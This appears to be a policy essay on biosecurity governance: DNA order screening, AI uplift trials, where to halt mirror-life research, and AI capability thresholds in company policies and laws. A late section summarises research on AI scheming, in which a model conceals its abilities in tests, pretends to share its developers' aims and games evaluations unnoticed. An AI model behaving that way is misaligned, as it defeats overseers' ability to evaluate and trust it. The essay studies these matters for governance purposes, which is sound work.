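A DNA synthesis company that screens orders pays for software, database access and staff to review flagged orders. A company that doesn't screen can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, and may attract customers whose orders would have been questioned elsewhere. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, since the companies that screen pay for protection that everyone shares.

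This helps explain why major American synthesis companies have asked Congress to regulate them. A rule for the whole market would impose the cost on their competitors as well. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins nevertheless warn that big firms cope with compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule could protect incumbents. They recommend clear public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small sellers can buy the checks instead of building their own systems.

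Screening mostly takes up customers' time, because they have to supply documents, answer questions about flagged orders and sometimes wait for a biosafety officer to confirm that the work is genuine. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the new American policy, expects it to give those officers a lot of extra work. Researchers without a well-known institution behind them are likely to find the customer check hardest to satisfy, even if their work is harmless. Kato and colleagues worry about laboratories and companies in poorer countries, and want any common standard to come with shared screening systems and training.

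According to Zakaria and colleagues, cost-benefit studies of screening in Britain and the EU found that it can be worth the money because the potential harm from inaction far exceeds the cost of the checks. The cost estimates are fairly solid, but the benefit estimates are much less so because they depend on how often someone would attempt a biological attack with synthetic DNA and how often a check would stop them.

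Screening is still a good way to separate dangerous uses from legitimate ones, because it checks individual orders and leaves the technology available to everyone. Most of the burden on legitimate users therefore falls on researchers who work with sequences similar to dangerous ones. Some of them are developing vaccines and treatments, so the speed of human review matters. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 include keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain.

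### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine, small enough for a laboratory counter, that makes DNA from a digital sequence. Its owner doesn't have to order each new piece from a company. Screening by companies therefore loses some of its value as these machines improve, as any control does when there is another way around it.

DNA synthesisers have existed since the 1980s. They make only short strands, so anyone who wants a long sequence still has to join many pieces together. Newer models that use enzymes instead of older chemical methods make longer strands, and the Arms Control Association expects their capacity to keep rising. Export controls cover some of the more capable machines, but manufacturers have reported breaking them unknowingly.

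Regulators have responded by moving screening into the devices themselves. The 2024 American framework covered the sale of benchtop devices. NSTM-6 goes further and requires new devices to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The proposed European act would also require devices to include screening functions.

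DNA synthesizers already in laboratories are the weak point in screening. The American policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about misuse of the many devices now in use. The Arms Control Association would also require owners to report any resale to a government agency. Delay has longer-lasting effects here than in screening by companies, because a machine sold this year without a built-in check may run for many years, while a company that starts screening next year will check all its orders from then on.

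### Is DNA the hardest step?

Screening can be useful even if getting DNA is not the hardest step in making a biological weapon, since halving the chance of success at any step halves the overall chance. But the difficulty of the other steps is central to judging the fear that cheap DNA and helpful AI will put such weapons within reach of amateurs. It also affects the case for controlling physical inputs such as DNA while leaving AI models open.

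Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris made the classic sceptical case in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity: Challenging the "Myths"* (2014). One of the five myths they challenge is that cheap, outsourced DNA synthesis makes it easy for terrorists to obtain dangerous agents. They argue that policy debate concentrates on materials and digital information and overlooks *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task, often alongside someone who already knows how. Written procedures leave out much of this skill. When two people follow the same instructions with the same materials, only the experienced one may notice that something has gone wrong and know how to fix it.

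Two historical cases give this argument considerable support. Hofman-Bang and colleagues recall that Iraq's weapons programme of the 1980s and 1990s produced biological agents in bulk but struggled to spread them effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological efforts in the early 1990s failed repeatedly. Screening DNA orders would not have made a difference in either case, because both groups used natural organisms and their difficulties did not come from obtaining DNA.

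The same researchers also describe how quickly part of the work has become easier. In 2002 a team took more than two years to build a small virus from synthetic DNA. By 2017 another team had built one with a genome about 28 times as long, reportedly in less than six months and for about $100,000. Both teams were specialists, so the comparison shows that experts have become much faster but is weak evidence about beginners. It does suggest that some work that requires skill in one decade can be bought as a product or service in the next, which weakens any argument that relies on tacit knowledge being a fixed barrier.

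AI might weaken it further by patiently tutoring people. The first large test of that idea, the 2024 RAND study whose null result Peppin and colleagues cited, covered only planning. Teams of three spent up to seven weeks on a plan for an attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well.

Later trials of written work found large effects. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those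 with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled part of the work of building a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group.

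This trial is the most direct evidence on the tacit-knowledge argument, and it supports Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, because about 94 percent of the novices failed, with or without AI. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, including one where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

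If a 1.4-fold improvement applied at each of five steps, the overall chance of success would rise more than fivefold. The models in the trial are also well over a year old. It would be reasonable to rely on the practical barrier for now, but unwise to plan on it for the 2030s.

The usefulness of customer checks also depends on who has the skill to do the laboratory work. If only trained biologists can do it, the potential attackers are the people most likely to have a genuine institution, a plausible purpose and an account with a supplier. Some won't need to order DNA at all. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Suppliers can much more easily turn away an amateur with no affiliation. So if AI begins to give amateurs the skill they lack, checks on DNA orders will become more useful, provided that those amateurs can't find one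 of the sellers that don't screen.

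## The dispute over which step towards mirror life to stop

Companies that screen DNA orders try to keep known pathogens from the wrong buyers. Nobody can yet build *mirror life*, a hypothetical kind of organism, so biologists can intervene earlier by stopping some of the research that would make it possible. Many biologists agree that nobody should build it, but they disagree about which step towards it to stop.

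Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call *chirality*, or handedness. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit other molecules differently, just as a left-handed glove doesn't fit a right hand. Known life uses almost entirely one form of its main molecules, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Someone would have to build one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

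*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, explained why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous. Immune systems rely on molecules that fit parts of a microbe, and many of these would not fit a mirror microbe. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It might still find food, since ordinary bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

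They thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

The warning reversed an earlier view. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a safely contained system for experiments because it would not interact with other life. Church later signed the *Science* article, along with researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria.

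### What the 2024 warning left open

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They applied this to bacteria with built-in safeguards too, such as dependence on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. Evolution or human error could undo the dependence, and anyone who had such a bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They asked funders to refuse projects that aim to create mirror bacteria.

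Scientists and ethicists at a June 2025 conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris also concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. Several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

The precursors are harder to agree on because they come from research with other aims. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* article and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that anyone building a mirror cell would need the ingredients and the recipe. The ingredients are mirror versions of a cell's many parts. Drug developers already make some of them, because the body breaks mirror molecules down slowly and tends to react to them mildly. The recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from non-living parts. Nobody has such a method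 even for ordinary cells, but many laboratories are looking for one to understand how life works.

Adamala and colleagues wanted to keep anyone from producing a mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, a chokepoint much like synthesis screening. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and said much synthetic-cell research should continue.

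That leaves a wide gap between a single mirror protein, which they would allow, and a complete set, which they would not. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) complain that the article says little about the steps in between. The complaint is a little harsh, since the article does name two components, but it has some authority because two of the five writers, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the article. The five fear that some readers will think it permits everything up to the point where making a mirror bacterium is almost trivial, and that others will think it forbids anything that might someday help. The stricter reading has no natural limit, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

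### A test for a good barrier

Evans and colleagues describe research as a slope with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They want barriers on the slope where work stops while scientists and the public weigh the benefits and risks of going further. A barrier can be moved later, so it is a pause that may or may not become a ban.

They judge a barrier by its clarity, meaning whether people can tell which side of it a piece of research falls on, and its significance, meaning whether it marks a difference people care about. A US National Academies report on gene editing failed on clarity when it approved editing only for serious diseases. Everyone counts sickle cell disease as serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, so research could slide from one condition to the next. A rule that allowed human-animal embryos only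 for animals below a certain intelligence would fail on significance. Intelligence varies continuously, so even if researchers could measure it, nobody could justify stopping at rats rather than pigs.

Evans and colleagues take as their model the line between somatic and germline editing. Somatic edits change cells in a living patient and are not inherited, while germline edits pass to descendants. The difference is easy to understand, most European countries have written it into law, and Evans and colleagues say the line has held for 50 years. Somatic editing, which is permitted, has produced treatments for sickle cell disease.

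The Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos in women, and the births became public in 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The line against implanting edited embryos was clear enough for almost everyone to recognise that he had crossed it, but it didn't stop him.

### Five places to stop

The earliest stopping point that Evans and colleagues consider is the creation of an ordinary, non-mirror *ribosome*. Ribosomes assemble proteins in every living cell, and nobody can yet make one from scratch that works well enough for a cell. Anyone who wanted a mirror ribosome would almost certainly start by learning to make the ordinary kind, so stopping here would block all the later steps. It would also mean giving up the most, because biologists would lose a fuller understanding of how cells make proteins and perhaps more powerful protein drugs, neither of which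 need involve mirror molecules. A finished ribosome would be easy to recognise, but the work leading up to it would look like ordinary biochemistry, so separability, in the sense used for fissile material, is poor.

Stopping short of the *mirror ribosome* would spare that research. Evans and colleagues argue that scientists could safely make mirror versions of any other component as long as nobody has a mirror ribosome, because a cell can't live without a ribosome to make its proteins. They also say it would be "crystal clear" if a scientist had crossed this line. The main loss would be a cheaper and faster way to produce mirror drugs.

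A later step would be to enclose mirror machinery in a *membrane or cell wall*. A ban on this step would allow a mirror ribosome to work in a test tube but not inside anything that resembled a cell. The line is easy to see and its meaning is obvious, since every cell has an enclosure. Relatively little research would be lost, although a regulator would have to write the rule carefully because some researchers hope to deliver drugs in tiny capsules made of mirror proteins. The drawback is that little would remain to be done after this step, and scientists or companies that had invested in reaching it might be hard to stop.

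*Blocking reproduction in the laboratory* would permit a mirror cell that could not copy itself. The danger comes from uncontrolled growth, so this rule addresses the harm directly, and the public already recognises the idea of a self-copying organism as dangerous. The rule would prevent little research other than the study of cells that reproduce. But Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone would do all the work needed to make a non-replicating mirror cell if they could not then make one that replicates. A scientist who watched the cells divide would clearly see that the rule had been broken, but probably no one outside the laboratory would.

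The lowest of the five is *blocking reproduction outside the laboratory*. Scientists could make mirror bacteria that multiply, as long as the bacteria could survive only in tightly controlled conditions. Almost all research could continue. The *Science* article rejected this arrangement, arguing that safeguards fail and that others can remove them. Scientists might not notice that the line had been crossed until too late, because a bacterium that no longer depended on a special nutrient could look the same as one that still did.

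### How clear is the mirror ribosome line?

Evans and colleagues say they are not calling for any particular line, but they present the mirror ribosome as the strongest candidate and suggest that it could be prohibited for now. A ban at that step would spare research in non-mirror biology while still stopping well short of a living mirror cell.

It also works well as a chokepoint in one important respect, because any mirror bacterium would need mirror ribosomes, whatever route its makers took. But laboratories could make every other mirror component first, as this rule would allow. The ribosome would then be one of the last missing parts, and whoever made it would have much less left to do. The limits on mirror genomes and complete protein sets in the *Science* article would guard against this, so the two proposals work better together than either does alone.

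It is more doubtful that the mirror ribosome is a clear place to draw the line. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, has been trying to make a simplified version since 2016. In a commentary in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) writes that his group is still years from success and that the simplified ribosome would produce only short chains and small proteins of perhaps 300 amino acids. A regulator would have to decide whether such a device counts as a mirror ribosome. If it does, the rule would stop a useful but weak tool. If it doesn't, the regulator would have to decide how much more capable a device must be to count, which brings back the sliding scale that Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

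A clear line can also be hard for outsiders to monitor. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but no inspector visits biochemistry laboratories to look for mirror ribosomes. Outsiders would normally learn about a mirror ribosome only from the published work, after the scientists had already crossed the line.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, held a workshop on these questions in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records individual opinions rather than a consensus. Andrew Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line because it might offer a workable path to a self-replicating system. Joel Schneider asked how hard the remaining steps would be after a mirror ribosome, and noted that significant technical hurdles might remain. Nobody had a firm answer, but where to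 draw the line depends on it. Society could allow mirror ribosomes for drug production and stop at a later step if the remaining steps are very hard, but even drawing the line at the mirror ribosome may be too late if those steps are easy.

Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, told the workshop that early bans often covered more than their drafters intended. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s were prompted by concern about attempts to produce a cloned child but also covered laboratory work. Restrictions on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research because they defined a fetus as the product of conception. Charo also criticised the 2015 call to delay heritable gene editing until there was "societal consensus". Nobody had defined the consensus, so there was no way to tell when the delay should end, and she considered the call a veiled one for prohibition. Barriers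 like those Evans and colleagues propose would face the same objection unless someone states in advance what evidence would justify moving the barriers.

### Stopping well short of the endpoint

A scientist from RAND answered Evans and colleagues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a set of replies published in Issues in Science and Technology in autumn 2025. The scientist agreed that pause points are an excellent way for legitimate researchers to debate what to allow, but pointed out that some people will not follow the rules. With most dangerous technologies, society can limit the damage from rule-breakers and recover from it, but a mirror organism might be an exception.

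Groups that want to cause a catastrophe can't currently do the long and expensive research needed to create mirror life. They could succeed only if legitimate laboratories did most of it first. The reply therefore calls for a *firebreak*, which means stopping permitted research so far short of a mirror organism that these groups would find it essentially impossible to do the rest. It concedes that the firebreak might rule out some beneficial work and look excessive compared with the precautions taken against other hazards.

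A simple calculation with invented numbers supports this argument. Suppose four unsolved steps stand between today's science and a mirror bacterium, and a hostile group has a one-in-ten chance of solving each. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. If legitimate laboratories solve two of the steps and publish their methods, the group's chance could rise to about one in 100, even though nobody has broken a rule. Pausing before the next step would not reverse that increase. Each time researchers stop before a step, deliberate and decide to go on, they may also leave fewer steps for everyone else to solve.

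Adamala and colleagues had already suggested roughly how wide the gap should be, wanting anyone who tried to make mirror bacteria to face multiple steps that were scientifically difficult, expensive and slow. Oehm draws a similar lesson from the history of science regulation. He thinks the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach then leaves the world at risk. NTI's *Risky Business* also asks scientists and security experts to set research boundaries before work comes uncomfortably close to a mirror organism.

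None of this settles where the firebreak should go, and the RAND reply doesn't name a step either. The firebreak's width would also change over time. If every mirror laboratory stopped tomorrow, other researchers would still be trying to work out how to build ordinary synthetic cells, and their success would remove one of the largest remaining obstacles to mirror life. So a firebreak needs regular review even if nobody crosses it. The *Science* article calls for such reviews as new pathways open.

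RAND published its fuller strategy on 31 July 2026. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They think rules that adapt as the science develops would give little protection, since there are few reliable early warnings. They are more pessimistic than Evans and colleagues, who treat each barrier as a warning.

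Kalra and colleagues focus mainly on international restraint. They want the United States to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to engage other scientific powers, above all China, through open collaboration and shared risk assessments. They regard secrecy as infeasible and destabilising. There is a strong practical case for including China, because Zhu's laboratory there is one of the leading groups trying to build a mirror ribosome, and an American ban on mirror ribosomes that China did not share would not affect its work.

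### The case for continuing

Zhu says that a ban on molecules or organisms of either handedness that endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. But he objects to halting research on mirror molecules over an organism that is far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far, and a mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, many of them not yet characterised.

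The benefits are closer, with dozens of mirror molecules under development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu also describes calorie-free sweeteners, durable data storage in mirror DNA and long-lasting enzymes that break down plastic. The strongest opponents of mirror bacteria mostly accept this part of his case. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern, but notes that some scientists treat mirror ribosomes as a red line.

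The disagreement is therefore about the mirror ribosome, which Zhu expects would greatly speed up drug discovery by making mirror protein fragments in large numbers. He proposes moving the checkpoint to the first self-reproducing ordinary cell that scientists assemble from biological parts. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to make, so there would still be time after that milestone to write better-informed rules.

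Zhu's checkpoint would be easy to notice, but it covers only the method for building a cell and doesn't limit the production of mirror parts. If laboratories had already made good mirror ribosomes and many other mirror parts by the time someone built an ordinary cell, a mirror cell could require much less further work than it looks today. Zhu's confidence that there would still be time is reasonable on current evidence, but it depends on his own field continuing to move slowly.

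Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, takes a position between the two sides. He would prefer that nobody make mirror ribosomes, but told BBC Science Focus that he could accept their use in manufacturing if nobody took the next step of putting one into an organism or synthetic cell. Evans and colleagues warned that if anyone took that step, it could be difficult to stop the creation of mirror cells.

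Some scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics that don't depend on handedness. These are good reasons to test the claims about immunity, which researchers can do using mirror molecules alone. But antibiotics would do little for forests or wild animals, and the *Science* article's concern was that nobody could deploy countermeasures across whole ecosystems.

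*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes further arguments that researchers in Japan made at two symposia. Chikara Furusawa, who studies microbial evolution, argued that escaped mirror bacteria would lack nutrients and could not acquire useful genes from natural life. He thought they would probably die out before they could adapt if their genomes also lacked the means to make certain essential compounds. His argument mainly concerns accidental escape, while the firebreak exists for the case of a hostile group, which could choose a sturdier design.

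At one of the meetings, most attendees saw no problem with creating fragile mirror cells under strict containment. Daisuke Kiga, who supported research up to that point, acknowledged that someone might turn a fragile cell into a dangerous organism. He proposed controls on synthesizing the mirror genes this would require, modelled on the screening of ordinary DNA. Most of the researchers also resisted red lines when they imagined their own work being prohibited. That is a reason to involve people outside the field in drawing any line, though it doesn't mean the researchers are wrong.

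### How far the comparison with AI goes

The firebreak argument applies fairly well to AI. A few wealthy companies spend heavily to develop the most capable models, and others can build on whatever becomes public. A rule that covers only the last step, and that only careful developers follow, may take effect after those developers have made the earlier steps easy for everyone else.

The test of a good barrier is harder to apply to AI, because AI abilities usually improve by degrees, whereas a mirror ribosome is at least a distinct object, even if its first versions are feeble. A limit on how capable a model may be resembles the choice between rats and pigs. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed red lines for AI that carries out AI research and might rapidly improve itself. One thought that the more concrete a line became,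 the less it tracked the abstract risk behind it. Another warned that a line set too early could hold back beneficial development.

The comparison fails most clearly over who would lose from a ban. Nobody uses mirror bacteria, and WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from them beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. An article from Think Global Health says its authors know of nobody who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. However, Yoshihiro Shimizu of the Japanese institute RIKEN told one of the symposia that he has considered it one of the goals of synthetic-cell research, and that the work should proceed if containment can guarantee safety. Still, a few researchers who want to create mirror life are much easier to restrain than an industry with customers. Participants in Japan cited human cloning as a rare case in which an international ban has held, and noted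 that the benefits of cloning had been limited.

The AI abilities at issue are already on sale, and businesses pay for agents that can work through long tasks. At the same symposium, the artist Ai Hasegawa compared the mirror life debate with the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers for a six-month pause, after which development intensified. Mirror biology could also be sold commercially if researchers build a mirror ribosome. The chief scientist of a biotechnology company told the meeting that a mirror system for making proteins would probably go on the market if customers wanted it, though perhaps only for authorised clients. A government that tried to ban mirror ribosomes once they were on sale would have to take them away from drug companies already using them.

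## How AI rules define dangerous capabilities and their precursors

AI abilities improve gradually, so rules for AI rely on *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of the level of ability at which a developer or regulator must take further measures. These measures are usually safeguards, and a company can often still sell a model that crosses the threshold.

Companies wrote the first of these thresholds for themselves. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The thresholds most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB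 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Where three companies draw the line

The developers of the most capable public models each have a policy that sets thresholds at the dangerous capability itself. These policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

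| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for a new one | No threshold in this policy |
| OpenAI | *High*: real help for novices with known threats. *Critical*: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completing the production cycle without a person | *Critical*: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general instruction |
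| Google | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific of these. A model crosses it if it could fill the role of a rare specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The weapon would have to be capable of at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic regards the scarcity of these specialists as the main barrier to such weapons, so the threshold is in effect defined by the rate-limiting step in developing them.

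Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in a separate document that it wrote to comply with Californian law. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a system of tiers that also covers weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier models had reached High at most. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

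Meanwhile, OpenAI had slowed down more generally. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. One reason was a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. By mid-November, customers could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

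The threshold therefore worked better as a trigger for expensive precautions than as a plan. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had pointed out that the company did not specify how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI says it defined many of the security requirements during the weeks when it already needed them.

### Ability and added harm

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do. An evaluator can test for this capability on a well-defended computer system without asking whether anyone would use the model to commit a crime. Google's thresholds describe the harm a model adds, so Google has to estimate how much damage people would do with and without the model.

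Added harm is closer to what regulators care about, because it accounts for the other steps in an attack. If every DNA seller began to screen its orders, the same model would add less harm. But estimating added harm requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would fail, and there is almost no record of biological attacks. Testing a model's abilities requires less knowledge of the world, but the result may matter little if another step still stops attackers.

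How much harm a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success with the internet alone and a 5 percent chance with either of two AI models. Each model adds four percentage points compared with the internet alone, but nothing compared with a market where the other model is already on sale. Both developers can then truthfully say that their own model makes no difference, even though the chance of success is 5 percent rather than 1 percent.

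The companies' definitions avoid this problem by comparing models with a fixed point in the past. According to METR, OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to the tools available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

Companies may also consider competitors' models when deciding what to do about a threshold they have crossed. Google may judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows such arguments too, but if one plays a major role in a decision, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small.

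Competition has also changed what Anthropic promises. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it makes the policy's strictest terms depend on what other companies do.

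### Harm in the statutes

California and New York define dangerous capabilities by the harm they could cause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

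SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it doesn't prohibit them from building a model with dangerous capabilities. The legislature defined those capabilities, and each developer chooses the thresholds in its framework that determine how close its models may come to them before it must act.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's approach.

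The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives companies less freedom over where to set their thresholds. METR notes that signatories must define measurable capability tiers for each major risk, including at least one above the model's present level. Astra's case suggests that they should also write down, at the same time, how they will respond if a model reaches that tier.

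### Breaking a capability into earlier skills

A threshold set at a dangerous capability gives no warning that a model is getting close to it. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) proposed tracking the skills that lead up to the capability. Both worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Pistillo and Stix use the term *precursory capabilities* for simpler skills without which an AI system could not have a given dangerous capability. Lawyers would call these "but for" conditions. In Pistillo and Stix's example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to know about locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

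The idea comes from event trees, diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills in causal order and divide them into zones that darken towards a *red line*, their term for a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Elsewhere the term often means something a rule would forbid outright.

Their worked example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. In the palest zones, a system can reason about itself, achieve goals and understand that others can affect it. Further along, it can reason about its oversight and about how its goals differ from its overseers'. It can then work out that it is less likely to succeed if anyone discovers those goals, and that it would need to evade or weaken the oversight. In the darker zones,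 it can act on that reasoning, for instance by hiding its abilities in a test or pretending to share its developers' aims, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red end, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Pistillo and Stix propose disclosure rather than prohibition. A developer would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursory capability as soon as it found the capability in its own tests, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model moved through the zones, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with foreign institutes that could keep it secure.

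Companies at the time generally published such information much later, when they released a model or sometimes afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's safety report that August. The AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has high-impact capabilities, and Pistillo and Stix consider even that late.

Disclosure fits these skills because most of them are hard to separate from what makes an agent useful. An agent that can't achieve goals or take account of other people is of little use to customers, so a ban on the pale zones would remove useful products long before anything dangerous existed. Reporting keeps those products on the market, but it doesn't reduce the risk by itself. The institute that receives a report needs the authority and the will to act on it.

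Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises a companion paper that proposes using precursory capabilities to trigger the safeguards in companies' own policies, with standards bodies agreeing on a common list of these capabilities.

A list of precursor skills would be difficult to write because it requires establishing which skills are necessary. Pistillo and Stix present their scheming figure only as an illustration. It seems plausible that a system must understand oversight before it can decide to undermine it. But a model might also learn in training that answers which conceal mistakes receive better marks, and keep concealing them without reasoning about oversight. It would then bypass several of the zones in the figure.

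### Tripwires and the hardest test

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) defines a *tripwire* as the condition in a developer's promise that, if a model has a certain capability, the developer will either have certain safeguards in place or delay development or release.

He proposes six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
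- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

Karnofsky sets a high bar for what belongs on the list. The threat should be plausible, fairly near, and hard to reduce cheaply. It should also carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Those figures are 10 to 100 times the property damage threshold in SB 53. The higher bar makes sense because a tripwire can delay a product that would do a lot of good, whereas SB 53 mainly requires a company to plan and publish.

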